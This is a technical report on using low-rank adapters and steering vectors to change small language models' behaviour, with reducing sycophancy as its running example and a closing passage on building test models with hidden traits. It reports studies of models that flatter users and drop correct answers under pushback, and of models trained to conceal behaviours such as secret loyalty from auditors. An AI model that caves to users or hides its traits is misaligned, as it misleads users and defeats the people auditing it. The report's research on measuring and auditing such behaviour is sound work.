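# Low-rank adapters (LoRA) for controlling language model behaviour, and how they compare with steering vectors

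## Background: what it means to control a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to reply like an assistant. The people who run such models often want more of some habit (staying in a persona, refusing dangerous requests) or less of another (flattery, refusing harmless requests). Low-rank adapters and steering vectors can make such changes with little compute and without retraining the whole model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), is a small trained addition to the model's weights. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations while it runs. Both are practical on a small model, meaning one of roughly 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, which a single graphics processor (GPU) can hold and adapt. People use them for many of the same jobs,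 and it is not obvious in advance which will do a given job better or what else it will change in the model's behaviour.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens and comes in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The 1.5-billion-parameter version is a useful example. It has 28 layers, and *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) lists its width as 1,536, so it represents each token at each layer as a vector of 1,536 numbers.

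The computation starts by looking up a vector for every token. Each layer then applies two blocks in turn. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither block overwrites what it reads. It adds its output to the existing vector, so that, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

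x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers around it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

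Weights are the numbers inside the blocks. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the vectors that the blocks compute for one input, and they last only for that run. A 200-token conversation passed through Qwen2.5-1.5B produces 28 × 200 = 5,600 residual-stream vectors, one per token per layer, all from the same weights.

### Next-token loss and fine-tuning

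Training adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

During training, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the penalty and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. Pretraining repeats this over a very large amount of text to produce a base model. To get a chat model, developers continue training on example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually train the model towards replies that people, or models standing in for people, preferred.

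In full fine-tuning, this later training can change every weight. This is the most direct way to alter a model, but it uses a lot of memory and produces a full copy of the model for every variant. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also lists catastrophic forgetting as a risk, meaning that the model loses older abilities as it acquires the new one.

### Behaviour, and the case of sycophancy

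A behaviour is a tendency across many inputs. It differs from knowledge of a fact, such as the capital of France, which a handful of questions can check, and from a skill, such as long division, which is something the model either can or can't do. One flattering reply is weak evidence that a model tends to flatter, because chat programs usually sample tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. To measure a behaviour, a researcher picks a set of inputs and a rule for scoring replies, then averages the scores. Controlling the behaviour means moving that average in a chosen direction. The set of inputs is part of the definition, because a model can change on one set and stay the same on another.

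A useful example throughout this report is making a small chat model less sycophantic, so that it stops agreeing with its users' mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one of its examples, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologised and switched to India. It had just given the correct answer, so the problem was its behaviour rather than missing knowledge.

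Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants for sycophancy in four ways. They checked whether the assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it, dropped correct answers when challenged, shifted their answers towards a user's guess, and repeated a user's wrong attribution of a famous poem. All five were consistently sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and a wrong suggestion from the user cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

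Those models are old, but more recent results for small open models look no better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of 7–8 billion-parameter models, from base model to final release, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. When the question was preceded by "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option, the post-trained models chose X on 12–52% of the items they would otherwise have got right. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, they chose X on 61–100%. For several models, confidence in the original answer made little difference, and every post-trained version of OLMo-2 abandoned all the answers it had been most confident in.

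The two situations also seem to have different origins. Yao and colleagues found that every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt. Giving way to a bare "Are you sure?" was largely absent from the base models they could measure but present in every post-trained one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from inside the network. It found that a stated opinion enters the residual stream early, through a small number of attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention block), and biases the answer the model retrieves later. Content-free pushback works through a different set of heads.

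Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, go further and argue that sycophancy has three modes. A classifier given only the text told them apart with 57.8% accuracy, while one given the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. With 948 situations and activations that typically run to thousands of numbers, perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds unless it holds on examples the classifier wasn't trained on. Still, an adapter or steering vector built from one form of sycophancy might miss another.

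A model should still be able to change its answer, because users are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to the user as part of the general process by which models revise their answers in light of new information, and warns that suppressing it may make a model less responsive to context in general. According to Yao and colleagues, a model that handles disagreement well keeps a firmly held answer when the user objects without giving a reason, gives a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and changes its answer more readily when it was unsure. None of the 13 models they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in some of them.

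### Prompts, adapters and steering vectors

Ostermann and colleagues sort the methods of adapting a model by what they change.

Prompting changes the model's input. An operator puts an instruction before the conversation, such as one telling the model to keep a correct answer unless the user gives a reason against it. The operator can undo the change by deleting the instruction.

An adapter changes the model's weights. Training keeps the original matrices frozen and fits a small correction to add to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. Unloading the adapter restores the original model. If someone has merged the correction into the weights, subtracting it also restores the original.

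A steering vector is a fixed direction, often computed from contrasting examples, that changes a model's activations when added to the residual stream at one or more layers during each forward pass. It doesn't alter the weights, so turning off the addition undoes the change.

Prompting is the baseline that the other two methods have to beat, since it needs no training and no access to the model's internals. Ostermann and colleagues note that its results shift with the phrasing of an instruction and the order of any examples, and that everything has to fit in the context. Still, a simple instruction might reduce sycophancy considerably. Yao and colleagues ran their chat models without a system message, where an operator's instructions normally go, so the 61–100% figures describe models that had not been asked to stand firm. Improving on those figures therefore doesn't show that an adapter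 works better than a one-sentence instruction. Ostermann and colleagues also report that steering research has mostly compared steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning or adapters.

A useful comparison has to settle four things. The first is whether the behaviour appears or, for sycophancy, goes away. The second is which inputs this holds for, since a model trained to keep its answer on trivia when the user names a wrong option may still give in on a medical question, or after a bare "Are you sure?". The third is how many examples and how much computing time the method needs, how many hours it takes to find good settings, and how much the method slows the model down when it runs. The fourth is what else changes, which for sycophancy includes general ability, fluency and whether the model still accepts a correction when it is wrong.

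### How researchers score a behaviour

Multiple-choice tests are the cheaper way to get a number. The researcher shows a question with lettered answers, one of which displays the behaviour, and reads the logits of the letters at the point where the model is about to answer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses two options per question and computes

π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

where z⁺ is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and z⁻ the logit of the opposite answer. The average of π over all questions is the behaviour's score. One pass through the model per question is enough, and no second model has to interpret the reply, which is why Yao and colleagues chose the format.

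The average of π can rise without any answer changing, because it is a probability. Counting changed answers can also mislead, because the count depends on how confident the model was to begin with, as Yao and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a model gives the correct option C a probability of 0.7 and the wrong option B 0.1, so C leads by log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95. After the user suggests B, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.5. C's lead is now −0.22, a push of 2.17 towards B, and the answer flips. A second model starts at 0.98 against 0.01, a lead of 4.58. The same push leaves C about 2.4 ahead, so the answer stays the same even though the user's opinion moved both models equally. An adapter that only made a model more confident would therefore lower the flip rate without reducing the influence of the user's opinion, and it would also make the model's wrong answers harder to correct. Reporting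 the push alongside the flip rate guards against this, as does testing whether the model still accepts good corrections.

For free text, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores each reply against a written rubric. The judge scores the text that users actually see, but it also makes errors of its own. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists the usual ones: a preference for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first or last, and for the judge's own writing. The rubric can also make scores unreliable, because the behaviour being scored is loosely defined. For example, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that the line between sycophancy and ordinary personalisation is unclear, so two careful rubrics may well score the same reply differently.

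*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 language-model judges with those of humans on which of two replies was better. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, the judges matched the humans 79–85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38–0.51. Kappa is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The gap between the two measures may overstate the problem, because the raw figure leaves out ties. With no ties and two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The differences between judges are harder to dismiss. On items with an objectively correct answer, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the worst judge to 0.88 for the best. Repeating the test does not expose a bad judge, since Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts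 every time but had the strongest bias of all 21 towards replies in one position.

Multiple-choice scores and judges' scores can disagree even when both are accurate, because they measure different things. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recounts a long line of criticism that choosing among given answers tests whether a model can rank them, which is a different task from producing an answer. A free reply can hedge, never end, or agree with the user in its first sentence and correct them in its third. Yao and colleagues found that the letter their models wrote matched the logits on at least 98.5% of items in nearly every condition, but they point out that a longer reply might still reach a different answer.

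Raj's experiments show how large the discrepancy can be. He steered four models of 7–8 billion parameters towards and away from several behaviours, using settings he had chosen on multiple-choice questions. A judge model (GPT-5.6 Sol), which was not told the condition, scored their free-text replies from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended in both directions: the mean score was 1.35 when he steered away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered towards it. Refusal changed as intended in only one direction. Steering against it lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered model. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way he steered. In 12 of 288 matched sets of replies, at least one reply ran on without ending, a failure that cannot show up in one-letter answers. There were only 24 prompts per behaviour,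 and nobody checked the judge against human readers, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It compared several ways of computing a steering vector, first on multiple-choice questions and then on the same questions without the options, with GPT-4 rating the replies from 1 to 10. The same method performed best on most datasets in both formats. This is compatible with Raj's finding, since changing the format can change how well each method works without changing their ranking. For the sycophancy case, a multiple-choice test is probably good enough to choose between two candidate adapters, but a poor guide to how often the model will still tell users they are right when they are wrong.

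## What a low-rank adapter is and how it is trained

Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in matrices. An attention block has query and key matrices, which determine the positions it reads from, a value matrix, which determines what it takes from them, and an output matrix. The MLP block has two or three larger matrices. Each matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W.

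Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than that. They kept W frozen and restricted ΔW to a product BA, so that the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that the practitioner picks.

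The product is easier to understand as a sum. With a₁ to aᵣ for the rows of A and b₁ to bᵣ for the columns of B,

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

The adapter measures how far its input points in the direction of each row of A, and adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to that measurement. A rank-8 adapter therefore makes eight measurements and can change the output in at most eight independent directions. If one of those measurements came to track whether the user has stated an opinion, the adapter could act differently depending on whether they had, whereas a steering vector is the same in both cases.

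A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4,194,304 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 2,048 weights in A and 2,048 × 8 in B, for a total of 32,768, or 0.78% of the original number. The total grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank-1,024 adapter would have as many weights as the matrix itself. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights.

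Hu and colleagues also examined what a trained adapter had changed in one query matrix of GPT-3. The original weights W had a size of only 0.32 along the directions that a rank-4 adapter used, compared with 21.67 along W's strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The adapter's size was 6.91, about 22 times the size of W along those directions, so in this case training had mostly amplified directions already weakly present in W. This fits the idea that a small adapter can bring out a behaviour the model already has, but the evidence comes from one matrix in a model trained on an ordinary language task.

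### Initialisation, scaling and merging

Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the original. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each is multiplied by the other.

The factor α/r keeps the size of the adapter's effect comparable across ranks. BA is a sum of r terms, so dividing by r turns it into an average. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this makes the expected first update the same at every rank. In its experiments, the early learning curves for different ranks were nearly identical.

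According to Hu and colleagues, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate when training uses the usual optimiser, Adam, so they set α once and did not tune it. Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32 throughout, which multiplies BA by 4 at rank 8 and by 1 at rank 32. Other researchers set α equal to r, which makes the factor 1 at every rank. A learning rate copied from one paper can therefore be several times too high or too low under another paper's convention. At rank 128, for example, α = 128 makes the first updates four times as large as α = 32 at the same learning rate.

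After training, an operator can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. To change adapters, the operator subtracts (α/r)BA, which restores W apart from rounding error, and adds the new adapter's product. Keeping A and B separate adds a little computation but lets the operator switch the adapter off to compare replies with and without it. It also lets one server hold many adapters for the same base model and apply a different one to each request.

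### One training step

In the sycophancy example, a training text might contain a question, a correct answer, the user's "Are you sure?" and a reply that keeps the answer and explains it. The program runs a batch of such texts through the model with the adapter on and computes the next-token loss only on the final reply, with the earlier turns as context.

It then works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each output h. If g is that gradient, the chain rule gives

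∂L/∂B = (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

summed over the tokens in the batch. The calculation has to pass through W to reach earlier layers, but the program never computes a gradient for W itself, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. The optimiser then moves A and B a small distance against their gradients.

For example, suppose the rank is 1, α/r is 1, x = (1, 2), the single row of A is (0.5, 0.5) and B is (0, 0). The measurement a·x is 1.5. Let g = (1, −1), so the loss would fall if the first output number were lower and the second higher. The gradient for B is then 1.5 × (1, −1) = (1.5, −1.5), and the gradient for A is zero because B is zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, B becomes (−0.15, 0.15). For the same input, the adapter now adds 1.5 × (−0.15, 0.15) = (−0.225, 0.225) to the output, in the direction that lowers the loss. For the input (2,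 −2), the measurement is zero and the adapter adds nothing.

From the second step on, A also changes. Its updates have little effect at first, because B multiplies them and B is still small. Thinking Machines Lab notes that learning therefore speeds up as B grows, and suggests that this is why short runs need a higher learning rate.

### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices and froze the MLP blocks for simplicity. On GPT-3, with 18 million trainable parameters in each case, adapting the query and value matrices gave 73.7% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, while adapting the query and key matrices gave 71.4%. Many later papers copied the attention-only choice, although Hu and colleagues had not compared it with adapting the MLP matrices, which they left to future work.

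Later comparisons favour adapting more of the model's matrices. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) could match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model only with adapters on every linear layer of the transformer blocks, not with adapters on the query and value matrices alone. Thinking Machines Lab found that the MLP matrices matter most. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, though both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no gain, whereas Dettmers and colleagues had seen one. Adapting all the matrices is the safe choice, since both groups found that adapting attention alone was worst.

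A possible reason, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is that the matrices with the most parameters have the most influence on how the model's predictions change early in fine-tuning. In most models those are the MLP matrices, so an adapter that leaves them out can't follow the path that full fine-tuning would take.

### Rank, capacity and parity with full fine-tuning

On WikiSQL, Hu and colleagues got 73.4% accuracy with rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices and 73.5% with rank-64 ones. They warned that such a low rank wouldn't be enough for every task, since teaching a model a language it had barely seen would probably need a much higher one.

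Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying a range of learning rates for each. It trained the models on Tulu3 (instructions and replies) and OpenThoughts3 (worked reasoning). High-rank adapters followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters eventually fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

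Thinking Machines Lab concludes from this that parity requires adapters on all layers, especially the MLP ones, and that their capacity must exceed the information in the training data. Earlier work cited by the company found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and language datasets usually carry around 1 bit per token. A sycophancy dataset of 2,000 replies of 200 tokens each therefore holds at most about 400,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could store about 6 million. This rough estimate suggests that a low rank is unlikely to limit a behaviour adapter, though it doesn't measure how quickly the adapter learns.

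The same arithmetic helps to explain why LoRA sometimes does worse than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt–response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of raw text in the other. Thinking Machines Lab cites the paper as evidence that LoRA falls behind when training resembles pretraining. Twenty billion tokens carry roughly 20 billion bits, but even a rank-256 adapter on all of Llama-3.1-8B has only 0.70 billion parameters, which can store about 1.4 billion bits.

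Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, needs even less capacity. With the kind of algorithm Thinking Machines Lab used, each attempt provides roughly one bit of information, so 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. In the lab's experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

For supervised training, the parity claim is based on next-token loss, and Thinking Machines Lab did not score sampled replies. Two models with the same loss may still differ in how often they give in to a user, or in what else training has changed. With the 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the company says may be due to random variation between datasets. Parity in loss is still a good reason not to begin with full fine-tuning. Hugging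 Face has a guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, to reproducing the settings in TRL, its training library.

### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and it's the setting that most needs tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, with a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models giving a factor of 9.8. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the factor seemed closer to 15, though the company calls that evidence anecdotal. The best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten. The company's attempt to derive it gives the model's width divided by 2α, which for a width of 4,096 and α = 32 would be 64 instead of ten.

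Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tried twelve learning rates at each of three batch sizes (the number of examples per update) while training Gemma-3-1B on mathematics. These are some of their accuracies for plain LoRA, in per cent, with both r and α at 128:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.000063 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
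| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.00063 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |

All three batch sizes reach about 20% accuracy, but at different learning rates. A learning rate of 0.0011 works best for a batch size of 128 but lowers accuracy by about 8 points with a batch size of 16. Accuracy declines gradually at learning rates below the best value and collapses not far above it. Lee and colleagues recommend fixing a small or medium batch size and using the available computing time to tune the learning rate.

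Thinking Machines Lab also found that, on a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew. Raising the rank did not help. The likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so this gap is easy to avoid.

There is less evidence on how many passes to make over the training data. Thinking Machines Lab used a single pass in its main experiments, but behaviour datasets are often far smaller than Tulu3. A set of 1,000 dialogues in batches of 16 gives only 63 updates per pass, which may be too few for B to grow much. More passes train the adapter further but also increase the risk that it memorises the wording of the examples.

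For the sycophancy adapter, a reasonable first attempt would be plain LoRA on all attention and MLP matrices, with rank 16, α = 32 and a batch size of 16. Training could be run at three learning rates, such as 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, with up to three passes through the data at each. The loss on held-out dialogues would show which runs had failed or begun to memorise. The choice among the remaining runs should depend on how the model behaves on new questions, including some where the user is right.

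### Do the newer variants do better?

Researchers have published dozens of variants of LoRA, often with large reported gains. PiSSA, for instance, starts A and B from the strongest components of W instead of random numbers and zeros. DoRA trains the size and the direction of the weights separately, with a reported 37.2% gain on commonsense reasoning. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 earlier studies of such variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate, and only one had considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

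They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, tuning the learning rate separately for each. On Qwen3-0.6B, trained on mathematics, all ten methods peaked within 0.84 percentage points of each other. They also tested plain LoRA and four variants on larger models. The gap between the highest and lowest peaks was 0.52 points on Gemma-3-1B for mathematics, 0.43 and 1.75 on Llama-2-7B for mathematics and code, and 1.81 on Llama-2-13B for mathematics. Some small differences depended on rank. For example, DoRA beat plain LoRA by 1.1 points on mathematics at rank 8, while PiSSA was behind plain LoRA at low ranks and slightly ahead at high ones.

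The methods did need different learning rates. PiSSA's best rate on Qwen3-0.6B was about a tenth of plain LoRA's. Lee and colleagues trace this to curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. In theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest curvature, and the largest curvature was about ten times as high at PiSSA's starting point as at LoRA's. A study that ran both methods at a low learning rate would therefore have favoured PiSSA without showing that it was better.

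*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports similar results. Plain LoRA's score rose from 54.22 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 90.75 at 0.0005, and several variants ahead at low rates lost their advantage as plain LoRA approached its peak.

Neither result rules out a better variant. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after a proper search. Lee and colleagues also kept the learning-rate schedule and adapter placement fixed, and they measured accuracy on standard tasks, so a variant could still be better at preserving the model's earlier abilities. But for someone training a behaviour adapter on a small model, trying a few extra learning rates looks like a better use of time than trying a new variant.

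### QLoRA, bias-only training and ReFT

Three related methods have names or formulas that are easy to confuse with LoRA.

QLoRA is LoRA on a compressed model. Dettmers and colleagues store each frozen weight in 4 bits, using a set of 16 values spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually have. Whenever the model needs a matrix, the program expands it to 16 bits, performs the multiplication and adds the adapter's output. Training changes only the adapter, which stays in 16 bits. This saves memory, and Dettmers and colleagues report no loss of performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning. The method is still in use. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to describing what proteins do. Merging is less convenient than with ordinary LoRA, because the merged weights either take up 16 bits each again or have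 to be compressed again.

Many network layers compute Wx + b, where the bias b is a vector that doesn't depend on the input. Bias-only training changes only these vectors and adds no matrices. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) applied it to BERT, an older model for classifying text, in which biases make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. On the large version, bias-only training scored 84.2 on average and full fine-tuning scored 84.1. On a reading-comprehension task, bias-only training did better with little data and full fine-tuning did better with more. The choice of parameters mattered, since training the biases in the smaller BERT scored 82.4, while training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters scored 78.5. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues got 71.3% on WikiSQL from bias-only training and 73.4% from a LoRA adapter with a third as many trained parameters. Some recent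 model families, such as Llama, have no biases in these layers, so a practitioner would have to add them first.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations. The residual stream has no weights of its own, so LoRA can't act on it directly, but ReFT can. In the main version, LoReFT, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, an activation h becomes

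h + Rᵀ(Mh + c − Rh)

where R and M are trained matrices with r rows each and c is a trained vector. Rh reads off r coordinates of the activation, Mh + c computes new values for them, and the edit swaps the new values in while leaving the rest of h as it was. A simpler version, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and comes out as h + Pᵀ(Mh + c), with P another trained matrix, which is close to a LoRA adapter applied to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues make these edits at chosen layers and only at a few positions at the start and end of the prompt, so no fixed change to the weights can reproduce them and merging isn't possible.

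*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the size of a rank-r ReFT edit as 2rn + 1 parameters for a model of width n, compared with n + 1 for a steering vector with a trained strength. At rank 4 in a model 1,536 wide, that is 12,289 parameters per edit against 1,537. On eight commonsense tasks with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% with trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's parameter count, and LoRA averaged 74.7% with 0.826%. However, Wu and colleagues did not rerun LoRA. They took its score from the paper that introduced DoRA and described it as tuned. Lee and colleagues later found that careful tuning removes most of DoRA's advantage over LoRA, so part of LoReFT's lead may come from the same weak baseline.

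Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, place a trained edit after each whole layer, where it can change everything in the residual stream at that point. They report average accuracy within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters, ahead of both ReFT and LoRA. The same question about the LoRA baseline applies here, but the result still suggests that where a trained change enters the network can matter as much as how many parameters it has.

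## Installing and suppressing a behaviour with an adapter

A low training loss shows that an adapter fits its training texts. Whether it also controls a behaviour depends on what those texts contain, which replies training makes more likely, and how the model responds to inputs unlike those texts.

### Installing, strengthening, suppressing and removing

Installing a behaviour means creating a tendency that the model barely had, such as switching to French whenever a rare code word appears. Strengthening a behaviour means raising the rate of an existing tendency. An adapter that makes a chat model more sycophantic usually does this, since most chat models are already somewhat sycophantic. Suppressing a behaviour means lowering its rate on the tested inputs. Removal is a much stronger claim, because it means that the behaviour doesn't appear on any realistic input, even if the format of the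 text changes or the model is later trained on unrelated material.

Suppose an adapter cuts the rate at which a chat model endorses its users' mistakes from 60% to 2%. To test whether the sycophancy is gone, a researcher drops the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue, such as the transcript of a phone call in which a customer tells an agent the wrong date. If the agent in the continuations agrees with the customer as often as it did without the adapter, the adapter has suppressed sycophancy in chat but hasn't removed it. A single flattering continuation would prove little, because a good model should be able to write a flattering character, so the researcher has to compare the adapted and original models' rates on the same texts.

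### The usual recipe for installing a trait

Most projects that install a trait begin with a prompt. For example, a developer who wants a small model to stand by its correct answers writes a system prompt asking for that and collects a few thousand varied conversations in which the trait could matter. A model then answers them with the system prompt in place. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, mostly used the model they were about to train, while other projects use a stronger model as a teacher. A model's own prompted answers probably differ from its usual ones mainly in the trait, so the adapter picks up less unrelated style.

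Next, an LLM judge discards the answers that don't show the trait. The developer deletes the system prompt from the remaining examples, leaving only the conversation and the answer in each. The developer then trains the adapter with the next-token loss on the answers.

Deleting the prompt is the step that moves the trait into the weights. Write s for the system prompt, x for the conversation and y for the answer. Without filtering, the average training loss is

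average of −log p_adapted(y | x) = KL(p(· | s, x) ‖ p_adapted(· | x)) + constant

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the adapted model answers without the prompt exactly as the original answers with it.

Suppose the original model keeps a correct answer 90% of the time with the prompt and 30% without it. If we count each reply as either "keeps" or "drops", the loss starts at 1.12 and reaches its minimum of 0.33 when the adapted model also keeps its answer 90% of the time. If the judge filters out every reply that drops the answer, all the remaining replies keep it, and the adapter can end up having a stronger effect than the prompt that produced its data.

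An installed behaviour can also end up too strong. A model trained only on examples of keeping its answer under pressure may keep it even when the user is right, so the data also need contrasting conversations in which the user gives a good reason and the model changes its answer. When Shenoy and colleagues trained behaviours with a trigger, they included contrasting examples that paired similar prompts lacking the trigger with normal replies. They also mixed in ordinary chats and, for some traits, rewrote answers that stated the rule outright.

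The last step is to test the adapter on new questions without the system prompt, and to run the original model on the same questions with and without the prompt. Comparing the adapted model's answers with the original model's unprompted answers shows how much the adapter changed the behaviour, while comparing them with the prompted answers shows whether training was worthwhile or the prompt alone would have been enough.

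### Supervised, preference-based and reinforcement objectives

The recipe above is supervised and shows the model only good replies, never bad ones. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p is the adapted model, p₀ is the model before training, β is a constant, often 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For the sycophancy adapter, y⁺ would keep the correct answer and y⁻ would apologise and switch. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 4 and lowers that of y⁻ by 6, the bracket equals 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

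However, the loss depends only on the difference. Lowering y⁺ by 5 and y⁻ by 15 also gives 0.31, even though it makes the model less likely to write the preferred reply. Adding some ordinary next-token loss on that reply helps counteract this.

Reinforcement learning, in which a judge or a program scores the model's own replies, suits behaviours that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. But the model has to produce the desired behaviour before training can reward it. If a model shows the behaviour in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts per question, about 92% of questions produce no success. Supervised training beforehand can raise that 1%. Reinforcement learning also trains in the judge's errors, so if the judge scores long replies higher, the model will learn to write long replies.

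Some evidence suggests that penalising bad replies helps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models not to admit to certain behaviours, using either good replies alone or KTO, a method that learns from unpaired good and bad replies. The KTO models admitted to less. Shenoy and colleagues likewise added a round of DPO after supervised training to favour accurate reports over invented ones. Neither project tried reinforcement learning on the same task.

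### Test models with hidden traits

Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters to build models for testing auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour in a model. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users and secret loyalty to a country. Llama 3.3 70B is far larger than the models this report mainly covers, but they also released versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

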